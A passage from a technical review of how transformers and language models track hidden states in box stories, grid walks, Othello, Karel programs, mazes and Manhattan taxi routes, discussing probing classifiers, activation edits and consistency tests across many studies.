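When a story includes "Remove the jar from Box 2", CodeLlama marks the word "jar" with what the researchers call a remove tag, which later makes the model less likely to name the jar. Erasing the tag from the activations at "jar" made the model list the jar again, but erasing it at the box number did not. The tag at "jar" therefore records that the jar was removed, but not from which box. This surprisingly crude method never causes an error in the original test, because no two boxes contain the same kind of object.

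Tang and colleagues used this finding to predict errors in three new kinds of story. The percentages show how often each model wrongly left out the object, as if the removal applied everywhere:

| Story | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each contain a pill. Remove the pill from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
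| Remove the peach from Box 1, then put it in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

The second story is the fairest test. The first contains an impossible instruction, and a reader might reasonably assume it was meant to say Box 3. The prediction failed for the larger model in the third story, so that model must have some way of letting a later "put" override an earlier "remove". Erasing the tag at a single layer corrected 59 to 74% of the errors in the first two stories, which is good evidence that the tag caused many of them.

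Tang and colleagues suspect that their models behave differently from those trained on shuffled objects because the box stories name every object that can appear in an answer. A model can find the right word and copy it. It can't do this with a grid story, since the answer, (4,7), appears nowhere in the example, so the box result does not settle what a language model does with a grid story.

Mental arithmetic is a closer comparison, since an agent in row 5 that faces north, moves two cells and then one more ends up in row 5 + 2 + 1. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) studied such sums in Llama-3-8B. For nearly half of the layers, they replaced the activations at each position with an average over other problems, which removed all information about the other numbers. They then let only the last position use information from the other positions, and only in two layers. The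 restricted model still solved 99.5% of the sums that the full model got right, so it did not need to compute 5 + 2 before the last position. The full model may still compute such partial sums, and a sum of three numbers is much shorter than a 40-line story.

### Writing each state

A transformer that writes down every state only has to make one update at a time, however long the story is. In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) looked for that update inside small transformers trained to write the state after each action. Their worlds had 60 states and 60 actions, which gives 3,600 pairs of previous state and next action, and exactly 60 of those pairs lead to each new state.

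The researchers swapped activations between inputs and found that the small feed-forward networks in the late layers, at the position of the last written state, contributed most to computing the new state. Individual units there responded to combinations that lead to the same new state, and the researchers matched 90% of the units in the last layer to a state this way. Together, these units act much like a lookup table for the update rule δ.

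The same study tested whether the network used the states it wrote. Each training sequence drew its actions from only one subset of the 60, while the test sequences mixed all 60, so a network working directly from the list of actions would have met unfamiliar combinations. The transformer that wrote its states got the test sequences right, but an LSTM that had learned the training sequences did not.

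Tang and colleagues point out that written reasoning divides a long story into shorter stretches. This may also help ordinary language models, because the study found that the information attached to box numbers became harder to decode as the list of instructions grew.

### Answers at once and answers after writing

Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *WMIP*, compared the two conditions on the same problems. Three people start with some points, then gain, lose or transfer points in three to seven updates, and the model has to say how many points one of them has. In the strict condition, the prompt asks for only the final number and allows 16 tokens of output. The researchers tested 18 models, of which these are a selection:

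| Model | 16 tokens, number only | 512 tokens, same prompt | 512 tokens, asked to write steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 93% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82% | 85% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65% | 65% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 58% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0% | 8% | 32% |
| All 18 models | 31.7% | 50.9% | 88.0% |

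In the first column, an answer can be marked correct only if it contains exactly one number. In the other two, the last number in the answer is scored. Claude Sonnet 4.5's zero doesn't measure its ability to track points, because the model reached the output limit on every problem. Claude Opus 4.5 reached the limit on 45 of 60. GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 gained nothing from the room for longer answers until the prompt asked for steps, so their first-column scores are better estimates of what they can do without writing out steps.

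Accuracy without written steps fell as the number of updates grew, from 44.4% after three to 0.8% after 100. With 50 or more updates, no model solved more than two problems in 20. Several of these models are now old, but *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* found no newer model that reliably handled even solvable rules.

The points test does not require a model to keep a state, because gains and losses add up to the same total in any order. A model can collect one person's changes and sum them at the end. In another set of problems, Hou and colleagues asked for the value after a person's first, second or third update, and accuracy was 53.3%, 36.4% and 30.0%. A model that stored only the latest value should have done best on the third. The opposite result fits a model that gathers updates when asked, since an earlier value involves fewer of them. It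 also fits a model that updates a stored value at each line, makes more errors as it goes and then looks back. The researchers say that final answers can't distinguish the two.

Verbal directions on a grid can depend on order. Sidhu and Hockenmaier (2026), in *Grid Spatial Understanding*, start an agent at (0,0), facing the positive y direction, and give it one to four instructions, such as "right 2, forward 1". In one version, the directions are fixed to the grid, so the agent ends at (2,1). In the other, the agent has a hidden heading because it turns to face the way it moves. "Forward" then means further right, and the agent ends at (3,0).

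The prompts contained a worked example with full reasoning, so the models answered after writing out their steps. Llama 3.1 8B got 99% of the problems right when directions were fixed and 33% when the agent turned. Mistral 7B fell from 88% to 30%. The grid and the arithmetic were the same in both versions, so this is better evidence that headings are hard for models than the maze comparison by Fan and colleagues. GPT-4o got 71% of the turning problems right, and Gemini 3 Pro got all of them right. GPT-4o made no errors on problems with one instruction, which never require it to use an updated heading, but its score dropped to 72% with two instructions and 44% with four.

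The written reasoning shows where some errors came from. GPT-4o once wrote that it was facing negative x and that a right turn would make it face positive x, when the correct direction is positive y. In other cases, models worked out the new heading correctly and then moved as if they had never turned. A model that writes a state down doesn't need to store it in activations, but it still has to apply the right rule to that state.

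The third test gives a less clear comparison. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, asked four models for the shortest path through a maze. These are the results for 5×5 mazes described as a list of connected cells:

| Model | Path only | Reasoning, then path | Path, then explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
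| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | 86% | 78% |
| GPT-5-mini | 32% | 30% | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 78% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 14% | 74% | 80% |

Three models did about as well when they explained the path after giving it (the last column) as when they reasoned first, even though a later explanation can't help a model find the path. They may have reasoned before giving the path despite the instruction, or something about the path-only prompt may have produced answers that the scoring rejected. Either way, the difference between the first two columns may not be due to reasoning alone.

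The maze task also tests planning more than tracking. A path is a list of cells, so the model writes down its position at every step even when it gives no reasoning. Because the mazes contain loops, scoring by exact match with one reference path could reject an equally short one.

Li, Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models lack a robust spatial world model, partly because Gemini's accuracy fell from 86% to 34% when the same kind of maze was presented as a grid of characters. The drop suggests that the model's method depends on the format. A second argument, that models treat repeated questions as new, is weaker. Gemini repeated its whole search when asked the first question again, but Claude Haiku 4.5 referred to its "previous analysis" and reused the distances. Repeating a calculation also doesn't show that the earlier result is missing from the activations, which the study did not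 examine.

### What a model says and what it does

In all these tests, the model has to give the state or a path. A model might answer correctly and still act as if the state were different. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) tested this with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. The models had to move log files into an archive without touching any locked file. The first message listed which files were locked. Later messages said that a file's lock had changed, but not whether the file was now locked. Each lock therefore worked like the lamp with a single button, and the models had to count the changes.

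When Qwen3-8B gave commands without reasoning, 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked file. When it reasoned before each command, about 2% did. For Qwen3.5-9B, the figures were 15.2% without reasoning and 3 to 5% with reasoning.

The researchers also stopped at various points in the history and asked whether a given file was locked. They measured how often a locked file got a higher "locked" score than an unlocked one, where 0.5 is chance. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B scored 0.99 on files whose lock had not changed since its value last appeared in the history. After an odd number of changes, it scored 0.28, well below chance, because it tended to give the old value. Reasoning raised this to 0.77. Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.56 after such changes, with or without reasoning.

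However, outdated answers do not explain most of the bad commands. When Qwen3-8B acted without reasoning, 106 of its 112 violations on log files involved a file that the history had last described as locked and whose lock had not changed since. Its answers about the state are almost always right in such cases.

When Qwen3-8B was given an accurate list of all the files and locks immediately before the command, the share of its attempts aimed at locked files fell from 49% to 32% on a fixed set of histories. It also attempted more moves with the list, so the total number of violations did not go down. With the model's own reasoning, the share fell to 6%. Reasoning seems to help the model both work out the state and connect it to the rule about locked files.

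The models' actions closely followed their reasoning. In one experiment, the researchers made pairs of histories, with a file locked in one and unlocked in the other, then swapped the reasoning between them. With reasoning written for the unlocked version, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 cases, compared with 45 when the file was actually unlocked.

Interventions on the activations suggest that the model's answer about the state depended mostly on activations at the words of the question, while its command depended more on activations from the earlier history. This fits a model that works out the answer when asked, so a correct answer to "where is agent1?" may not be the location the model would use to decide where agent 1 can go next. A grid test could check this by also asking the model to choose a legal move.

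Written states can also go out of date. When Qwen3-8B's notes said a file was unlocked but a later event locked it, the model moved the file in 31 of 75 cases if it did not reason again. Without the notes, it did so in 10. Similarly, in *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), a summary of up to 250 words, written without knowledge of the question, lowered scores below those of a system with no added step. When the whole history fitted into the model's input, working out the state at answer time was good enough.

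### Test designs that separate the three ways

The question should come last. If a question about agent 1 comes first, the network can follow agent 1 and ignore agent 2. Finding agent 1's cell at every line then won't show whether the network would have tracked it without the question.

The test should include questions about every agent. If none of the questions mention agent 2, a network may keep no record of it, just as the entity network kept no record of who was in each room. The lack of a record is then not evidence that the network works out states only when asked.

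Asking about each agent in a separate copy of the story is better than asking about all of them in one prompt. When Hou and colleagues asked for one, two or four people's points at once, the share of fully correct answers fell only from 28.6% to 23.3%. This small drop is weak evidence that models keep a joint record, because three models were nearly perfect on these problems and probably supplied most of the correct answers, and a model that writes four numbers can gather the relevant updates again for each one.

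Each story should have one question, at an unpredictable line. If the question always follows line 40, a network can learn to postpone all the computation until then. Asking after every line is also a problem, because training then forces the network to compute every intermediate state, as it did with the shuffled objects, and may create the record that the researchers are looking for.

To rule out the possibility that the model is writing the state down, the experimenter has to turn off any reasoning mode, limit output length and count truncated answers separately from wrong ones. The maze results suggest also checking that the answer comes before any explanation.

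None of these choices stops a transformer from attending to the whole story when it reaches the question. An experimenter could use the method of Mamidanna and colleagues to block the question from attending to all but the latest line about each agent. The network could still answer if it had stored each agent's current state there, but not if it needed the earlier lines. The experiment would need a control, because blocking attention can make a network fail for unrelated reasons. In the arithmetic study, accuracy collapsed when the researchers blocked attention to a start-of-input marker that carries no information about the numbers.

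## Reading the position from inside the network

Much of the evidence about shuffled objects and boxes came from readout classifiers, which can score well for reasons that have little to do with the network being studied. This problem is easy to see in grid worlds, because anyone can work out the cell and heading by hand.

### How a classifier could do the tracking itself

Suppose that a network's activations after one line of a grid story form a vector x of 512 numbers. A linear classifier for the heading is

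softmax(W x)

where W is a table of weights with four rows. Each row gives a weighted sum of the 512 numbers, which is the score for one heading, and softmax turns the four scores into probabilities. A classifier for the cell needs 100 rows. Training adjusts W and leaves the network alone. A nonlinear classifier adds a hidden layer:

softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂ x))

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, which lets the classifier respond to combinations such as "facing north and moving two".

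The main objection is that the classifier, rather than the network, may be tracking the position. Suppose x contains no current location, only a record of the lines so far: start at (3,5), turn north, move two. Given thousands of stories labelled with the true cell, a nonlinear classifier can learn to add two to the row. It would then output (3,7), and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the network had done the addition.

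Using only linear classifiers helps, but not always. When an agent steps in compass directions and no wall blocks it, its column is the starting column plus the steps east minus the steps west. That is a weighted sum, so a linear classifier can compute it from a tally of words. Relative turns and walls close this loophole, because the effect of "forward" then depends on what came before. (Henaff and colleagues avoided the problem in 2016 by reading the entity network's slots with the network's own output weights.)

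### Controls, edits and the Othello board

A common control is to train the same classifier on a network with the same design but random weights. This network's activations still depend on the input, but they contain nothing learned. Li, Hopkins and colleagues used this control in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), an influential experiment with Othello, a board game in which players place discs on an 8×8 board and turn over opposing discs they enclose. They trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million random games, written as bare lists of moves. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. A nonlinear classifier got 1.7% of the squares wrong at the best layer, compared with at least 25% for an untrained network.

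Linear classifiers had error rates above 20% until Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. A linear classifier then reached 99.6% accuracy. A network could likewise store an agent's heading relative to something other than north, so a classifier may score poorly only because the researcher chose the wrong labels.

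An untrained network can also be too easy a control to beat. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, trained networks on several versions of Othello and also trained classifiers on the lists of moves alone. In one version, players place discs next to their own colour and no disc ever changes colour. On a scale where 0 means guessing the most common content of each square and 1 is perfect, a linear classifier scored 0.988 on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained one. A linear classifier trained on the lists of moves alone also scored 0.988, so the gap between the two networks doesn't prove that training created a record of the board.

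Another control trains the classifier on random labels. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) describes how Hewitt and Liang (2019) did this for parts of speech, assigning each word a random one. If the classifier does well, it is flexible enough to learn arbitrary answers, so its score on the real labels is weaker evidence that the network encodes them. Jin and Rinard point out that this control can't rule out a classifier that works out positions itself from a list of actions. Such a classifier would also fail on random labels, because they have no connection to the agent's actions. Jin and Rinard's control changes the rules of the world instead.

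None of these controls shows that the network uses the information the classifier finds. Showing that requires intervening on the network's activations. For example, after a story that leaves agent 1 at (3,7), researchers could alter the activations until the classifier outputs (4,7), then check whether the network's answer also changes to (4,7).

Li and colleagues did this with single Othello discs. They adjusted the activations in small steps until the classifier's output for the disc switched to the opposite colour, then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The network made 0.12 errors per position on average, against 2.68 when they left the activations unchanged. The edits also worked on boards that no legal game could reach. Nanda and colleagues got a similar result (0.10 errors) by simply adding a vector at each layer. The network therefore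 uses its record of the board, but perhaps not for every prediction. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board.

### Programs that steer a robot

Jin and Rinard studied Karel, a robot from a programming language for beginners. Karel moves around an 8×8 grid that contains obstacles and markers. Its five commands are move, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick up a marker. Turns are relative to the direction Karel is facing, and a move into an obstacle does nothing, so the update rule resembles that of the random-walk task.

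Jin and Rinard had a network write the actions that turn a starting grid into a final one, whereas in a grid story the network is given the actions and has to find the final position. They generated 500,000 random programs of 6 to 10 commands and ran each on five random grids. Each training example contained the five pairs of starting and final grids, followed by the program. They trained a transformer with 350 million parameters from scratch to predict the next symbol in this text. The intermediate states, meaning the grids between the first command and the last, never appeared in the text.

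At the end of training, the network wrote a correct program for 92.4% of 10,000 new sets of grids. Any program that produced the right final grids counted as correct.

To look for the hidden states, Jin and Rinard recorded the network's activations as it wrote each command and averaged them over the layers. They ran the unfinished program to find the robot's actual position. Their classifiers predicted the robot's heading, its displacement from the start and whether it faced an obstacle. The decoding score is the geometric mean of the three accuracies.

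For the first half of training, the network wrote repetitive programs, about 10% of which were correct, and the decoding score fluctuated widely. About a fifth of the way through training, it answered every problem with nine commands to pick up a marker. The state of a robot that never moves or turns is very easy to decode, so high scores from this period mean little. The score was lowest between 50% and 75% of the way through, when the programs became more varied. In the last quarter, it climbed while program accuracy rose from 25% to over 90%. Over the second half of training, decoding score and program accuracy were strongly correlated, with an R² of 0.82 to 0.90 depending on the classifier.

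Accuracy also depended on how many commands the program had run. With two hidden layers, the classifier got the heading right 89.1% of the time after one command and 75.0% after eight. For displacement, the figures were 93.3% and 62.9%. The 93.3% is less impressive than it looks, because only one of the five commands moves the robot, so "hasn't moved" is usually right after a single command. One would expect accuracy to decline if the network tracks the robot and sometimes makes a mistake. The network can't simply have memorised the results of short programs, because no training program had fewer than six commands.

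### The same commands with different meanings

Jin and Rinard then tested whether the classifiers were working out the states themselves instead of reading them from the activations. They kept the programs and activations the same, changed what the commands meant, and trained new classifiers to predict the states the programs produced under the new rules. If the activations held only the starting grids and a list of commands, a classifier should learn the new rules about as easily as the original ones.

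They tried two sets of rules. One swapped left and right. The other changed every command, so that "turn right" moved the robot forward, for example, and "move" turned it left. These are the decoding scores at the end of training:

| Classifier | Real rules | Left and right swapped | Every command changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
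| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Every score fell, which Jin and Rinard take as evidence that the activations contain more than a list of commands. However, the larger drops may be partly because the new rules are harder. Two of the real commands affect only markers, not the robot's cell or heading. When every command has a new meaning, four of them turn the robot and one moves it, so the classifier has more changes to track.

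Swapping left and right doesn't have this problem, because the swapped world is a mirror image of the real one. The drops are small, between 1.7 and 5.9 points, as expected, because a classifier can often find the mirrored position by reflecting the real one.

The final grids could also explain the small drops. They are part of the input and show where the real robot ends up, which helps a classifier predict the real states more than the mirrored ones. Jin and Rinard also ran the network with blank final grids, though for a different purpose. In that test, for the state after the last command already written, the drop under swapped rules shrank from 4.5 points to 0.7 for the linear classifier and from 1.7 to 0.1 for the strongest classifier. The drops when every command changed were still 4.8 to 15.1 points.

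The change over training is better evidence. The gap between real and swapped rules was close to zero while the network wrote repetitive programs. It widened as the network learned to write correct ones, even though the two sets of rules stayed equally hard. When the final grids were blank, the linear classifier still showed this trend, but it was much smaller.

The network therefore probably stores something about the robot's real state. But the strongest classifier scored 76.1% when every command had the wrong meaning, so much of its 82.3% on the real rules could come from a record of the commands. Jin and Rinard call their control an intervention, but it changes the labels and not the activations, so it doesn't show whether the network uses the robot's position to choose the next command.

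### Position that the next move does not require

A network might keep track of an agent's position only because its training task requires it. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) describes a world that can test this. A walker with no heading starts at (0,0) and takes 20 steps up, down, left or right. The simulator picks its path at random from all 20-step paths that end at a fixed cell. The network, a transformer with one or two layers, has to predict each step from up to eight previous ones.

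In one version, the walker has to return to (0,0), and there are obstacles at (−3,0), (−1,0), (1,0) and (3,0):

```
row  1    .  .  .  .  .  .  .
row  0    #  a  #  b  #  c  #
row -1    .  .  .  .  .  .  .
```

At a (−2,0), b (0,0) and c (2,0), the walker has an obstacle on either side and can only go up or down. The grid is symmetrical, so each direction has a probability of one half in all three cells. A network that predicts only the next step can do so without distinguishing them. The paths beyond the next step differ, because the walker has to finish at b.

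The transformers kept the three cells apart anyway. The first attention layer gives roughly equal weight to all the steps so far and averages their vectors. After training, the vectors for left and right point in opposite directions, as do those for up and down, so opposite steps cancel out. For example, after right, right, up, left, the walker is at (1,1) and the average step is (0.25, 0.25). The layer also adds information about the number of steps t. In all versions of the task, the activations after this layer therefore amount to x/t, y/t and roughly log t, which together accounted for 86 to 99% of the variation.

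That last result is more informative than a classifier's ability to find the position. In a world without turns or blocked steps, a linear classifier could get the position from a tally of the four kinds of step, and even an untrained network might provide one. But a tally would also distinguish a walker that had gone left and right from one that had gone up and down, even if both ended in the same cell. The trained network keeps the coordinates and discards most of this difference.

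The researchers suggest that the network keeps positions it doesn't need because averaging takes little computation. The same operation works for every cell, and removing the distinction between a, b and c would take extra computation. They found almost the same geometry in networks trained with different destinations. The later layers then convert that geometry into the probabilities each version requires.

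The researchers also trained 60 recurrent networks, which predicted the next step just as well. These networks do need to distinguish the three cells, because they can't go back to earlier steps and the position affects later predictions. Linear classifiers could also find the position in their activations, but the coordinates explained only part of the variation, and no separate stage held them the way the transformer's first attention layer did. Two networks can therefore be equally accurate, and both have a decodable position, but organise the state differently.

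Averaging works because the order of the steps doesn't affect the walker's position. It would fail for Karel or the random-walk task, where the order matters.

### A coarse map in a language model

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for an internal map of a grid in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. They gave the model a text drawing of a grid, from 7×7 to 15×15, that showed walls, the agent and a goal. The model chose one step at a time towards the goal, and each prompt contained an up-to-date drawing, so the agent's position was never hidden. The experiment therefore tests what the model retains of a grid it has just read. They also tried partly hidden grids, but left these for future work because the model moved poorly on them, backtracking needlessly and walking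 into walls.

The classifier received activations from the end of the prompt and the coordinates of one cell, and predicted what that cell contained. Repeating this for every cell produced a complete map. A nonlinear classifier got about 70% of the cells right, with a maximum of 75.7% on 11×11 grids, where a linear one got 39.1%. The maps were blurred because the classifier usually labelled the agent's true cell correctly but gave several neighbouring cells the same label. Its single best guess for the position of the agent or the goal was less than two steps off on average, even on the largest grids. It was less accurate for walls. Map accuracy fell from 75% to 60% after the model had reasoned in words about its next step.

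The researchers then asked whether these inaccurate maps explained the model's mistakes. For every step that was not on a shortest path in the real grid, they checked whether it was on one in the decoded map. On average, 57.9% of these steps were on a shortest path in the decoded map. They conclude that a substantial share of the failures could come from an inaccurate internal picture of the grid.

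Chance could account for a good part of this figure. On an open grid, a step up is optimal whenever the goal is in a higher row, so if the agent and goal were in random cells, a given step would be optimal about 45% of the time. In grids with few walls, the decoded maps explained 82 to 88% of the mistakes, which is much more convincing, but in the most maze-like grids they explained only 37%. Across all steps, the real grid also predicted the model's choices better than the decoded map did, with an average of 86.9% of steps optimal in the real grid and 82.5% in the decoded one.

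Interventions did not confirm that the model uses the map. Arghal and colleagues replaced activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else and a different step was best. Replacing them at one of three layers never changed the model's choice in 456 attempts. Replacing them at all layers together always changed it, but doing so for the whole grid drawing is much like giving the model a different grid. The link between inaccurate maps and wrong steps is therefore still a correlation.

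### When editing the decoded state works

The failure of single-layer edits has several possible explanations, and the experiments by Brodjian and colleagues help distinguish between them. They used the same eight-layer transformer design for every world and edited the state in different ways. In one, they pushed the activations in the direction that changes a classifier's output, as in the earlier Othello work. In another, which they call an inverse map, they trained a small network to produce activations from a true state, then overwrote the real activations with its output for the state they wanted.

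They scored each edit from −1, if the prediction still matched the original world, to +1, if it matched the edited one. Besides the versions of Othello, they used a world in which two discs drift across a plane and the network receives only a one-dimensional strip of pixels from a fixed viewpoint.

| World | Linear decoding score | Edit along linear classifier | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Othello | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.81 |
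| Discs placed next to own colour, flipping | 0.947 | +0.35 | +0.66 |
| Discs placed next to own colour, no flipping | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.03 |
| Standard placement, no flipping | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.93 |
| Two moving discs | 0.872 | −0.10 | +0.59 |

Classifiers decoded the square colours most accurately in the version with standard placement and no flipping, where editing the decoded colours had no effect on the network's predictions. In this version each square always receives the same colour, so the list of moves already determines the board and the network does not have to store colours separately. A classifier can find the colours even in an untrained network.

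Brodjian and colleagues explain the pattern using the causal state, the smallest summary of the past that still allows the best possible predictions. Two histories share a causal state if they have the same possible futures with the same probabilities. Tests of networks trained on taxi routes are based on the same criterion. Training pushes a network to keep the causal state, which may contain less than the full state of the simulator. Brodjian and colleagues suggest that when the rules are more complicated, fewer summaries are simpler than the board and still predict as well.

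The moving discs show that a successful edit can also mislead. The inverse map changed the predicted picture, but seems to have done so by writing a rough version of the next picture into the activations. The network may never have stored the discs' positions as such. Similarly, on a grid, an edit in a late layer could insert the answer (4,7) without changing any record that the network would use for the next move.

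To encourage the network to store positions, the researchers changed the viewpoint from one picture to the next and withheld the new viewpoint until the network had processed the past, so the stored information had to work for every possible view. In a low-resolution version of the world, this raised the score for edits along the linear classifier from +0.21 to +0.55. The gain disappeared when the network still had access to the whole history after receiving the viewpoint.

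The choice of layer matters too. In standard Othello, edits worked best about halfway through the network and failed in the later layers, by which point the network had already extracted the necessary information from the board. Arghal and colleagues tested only three layers of GPT-OSS-20B, each separately, so they may have missed the right ones, or, as they suspect, the model may spread the information over many layers.

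The direction a linear classifier finds can also be the wrong one to edit along. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024), Spies, Edwards and colleagues trained transformers to find paths through mazes given as lists of connected cells. Earlier researchers had tried and failed to edit such networks along the directions found by linear classifiers. Spies and colleagues instead used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. One of their transformers used two features for every connection, a general one that marked the end of an entry in the list and one specific to that connection. They think the earlier edits failed because a linear classifier's direction mixes the two.

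Changing the specific features changed the paths. Switching a connection on worked better than switching one off, so a failed attempt to remove a connection is weaker evidence than a successful attempt to add one. However, these features represent the layout of the maze, not the current position of an agent moving through it.

Brodjian and colleagues measured only the next prediction after an edit. In a transformer, later positions can still attend to the unedited part of the history, so the researchers had to rewrite that history as well to make an edit last over several predictions. A recurrent network carries the past only in its stored vector, so it is easier to test over several moves.

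Editing the stored heading would be a stricter test than editing the stored cell, because a heading edit contains no cell and so can't insert the answer directly. Suppose agent 1 is at (3,7), facing north, and a researcher changes only the stored heading to east. If the next line is "agent1 moves-2", a network that updates its stored state should output (5,7) instead of (3,9).

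## Consistency across routes: the Manhattan taxi models

If a stored position guides a network's later predictions, the route the agent took to that position shouldn't matter. Researchers can test this without readout classifiers or edits by giving the network two histories that end in the same state and checking whether it allows the same continuations after both. They also give it two histories that end in different states and check whether it allows some continuation after one but not the other.

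These two conditions make up the consistency requirement. It rests on John Myhill and Anil Nerode's 1950s proof that a world with finitely many states needs exactly one state for each distinct set of legal continuations. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned this theorem into measurements and applied them to transformers trained on taxi routes through Manhattan.

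### Why a one-move test is too weak

This example uses a corridor of four cells, numbered 0 to 3. A step off either end is illegal, whereas in the earlier corridor it had no effect.

| Cell | Legal single steps | Two steps right | Two steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | right | legal | illegal |
| 1 | left, right | legal | illegal |
| 2 | left, right | illegal | legal |
| 3 | left | illegal | legal |

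One step left or right is legal from both cell 1 and cell 2, so a test of only the next move can't show whether a network distinguishes them. Two steps right separate the cells, because the second step would leave the corridor from cell 2 but not from cell 1.

Vafa and colleagues prove that a network meets the whole requirement if its next-move predictions are right after every possible history. But a network can score just below perfect without tracking anything. In a corridor of 1,000 cells, a network that always allows both directions is right in 998 of them. Vafa and colleagues' example is a version of Connect-4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. On a board with 1,000 rows, a network that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

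Longer continuations help only if they are legal from one state and not the other. For two boards in a smaller version of that game, one sequence of four moves is enough to tell them apart, but about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves are legal from both.

The requirement also works as a test only if some moves in the world are illegal. Fan and colleagues' random-walk task allows every action in every cell, so a tester would instead have to compare the locations the network gives after each continuation.

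### Compression and distinction

Let L(q) be the set of continuations that are legal from state q, and L_m(s) the set that network m accepts after history s. The network has recovered the world, in Vafa and colleagues' sense, if

L_m(s) = L(q) for every history s that leads to q.

They measure how far a network falls short by using the boundary between two states. This is the set of sequences that are legal from the first state but not from the second, each ending at the first step that is illegal from the second. For cells 1 and 2 of the corridor, the shortest is "right, right". "Left, right, right, right" is another, since its first three steps are legal from both cells and the fourth is legal only from cell 1.

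The distinction measure compares two histories that lead to different states. Recall is the share of sequences in the true boundary that the network accepts after the first history and rejects after the second. Precision is the share of sequences in the network's own boundary that are correct.

The compression measure takes two histories that lead to the same state, such as "right, right, left" and "right, left, right" from cell 0, which both end in cell 1. The true boundary between them is empty, so any sequence the network accepts after one history and rejects after the other is an error.

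A neural network gives every move some probability, so the researchers count a sequence as accepted if each of its moves has a probability above 1%. To test compression, they draw 30 complete continuations from the network after the first history and check whether it accepts them after the second. The pair fails if any move in that check has a probability of 1% or less.

This procedure does not check whether the continuations are legal. The two measures need to be read together, because a network that ignored its input would treat all histories alike and so get a perfect compression score, but its distinction recall would be zero.

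### Taxi routes as a tracking task

The street map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gives an origin and a destination, followed by compass directions such as N or SW and a stop symbol. It omits the intersections along the way, so the taxi's position is hidden after the start, as it is in a grid story. The directions are absolute, and the taxi has no heading. The main difference from the grid tasks is that training includes no questions about location, and the network only learns to predict the next symbol.

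Vafa and colleagues took origins and destinations from real taxi rides and connected them with two sets of routes, one of shortest paths and one of shortest paths with random delays added to the streets. They also made a third set of 91 million random walks, using the point where each walk ended as its destination. They trained transformers of two sizes on each set and kept the better one, which had 89 million parameters for the shortest paths and 1.5 billion for the other two sets.

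| Training routes | Legal next turn | Position classifier | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with delays | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| None (untrained network) | 3% | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scores of 100% are rounded. The networks were good at their task. For new pairs of origin and destination, 97% of the routes from the shortest-path network were the shortest possible, but its compression and distinction scores were poor.

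The random-walk network separated different states almost perfectly but failed the compression test for half of the states. It scored 100% when the researchers used continuations of a single move, so that test alone would have missed the problem, as in the corridor.

A compression score of 0.50 can come from a small rate of disagreement. Each pair is tested on thirty continuations of 80 moves, or 2,400 moves in total, and a single disagreement fails the pair. If disagreements were random, a rate of about one in 3,500 moves would fail half of the pairs.

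The score also depends on the choice of a 1% threshold. In a smaller sample, the random-walk network's compression was 0.16 with a threshold of 10%, 0.46 with 1%, 0.79 with 0.01% and 0.99 with 0.0001%. Vafa and colleagues note that distinction recall drops to 0.11 at the last setting, and conclude that the network's world model is incoherent at every threshold. But at 0.01%, distinction recall was still 0.97 and distinction precision was 1.00, much better than the result in the table. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, call the threshold ad hoc and propose a test that doesn't use one.

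The shortest-path network may have difficulty partly because of the histories used in the test. These are random walks that end at the chosen intersection, and the network was trained only on shortest paths.

### The reconstructed map and the detours

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that each network's routes imply. They sampled 6,400 random pairs of origin and destination, had the network produce a route for each, and fed the routes to an algorithm that draws streets between the true intersections. The algorithm draws only real streets for a legal route, but when a route takes a turn that doesn't exist, it adds a made-up street up to half a mile long and places the far end where the most later turns will be legal.

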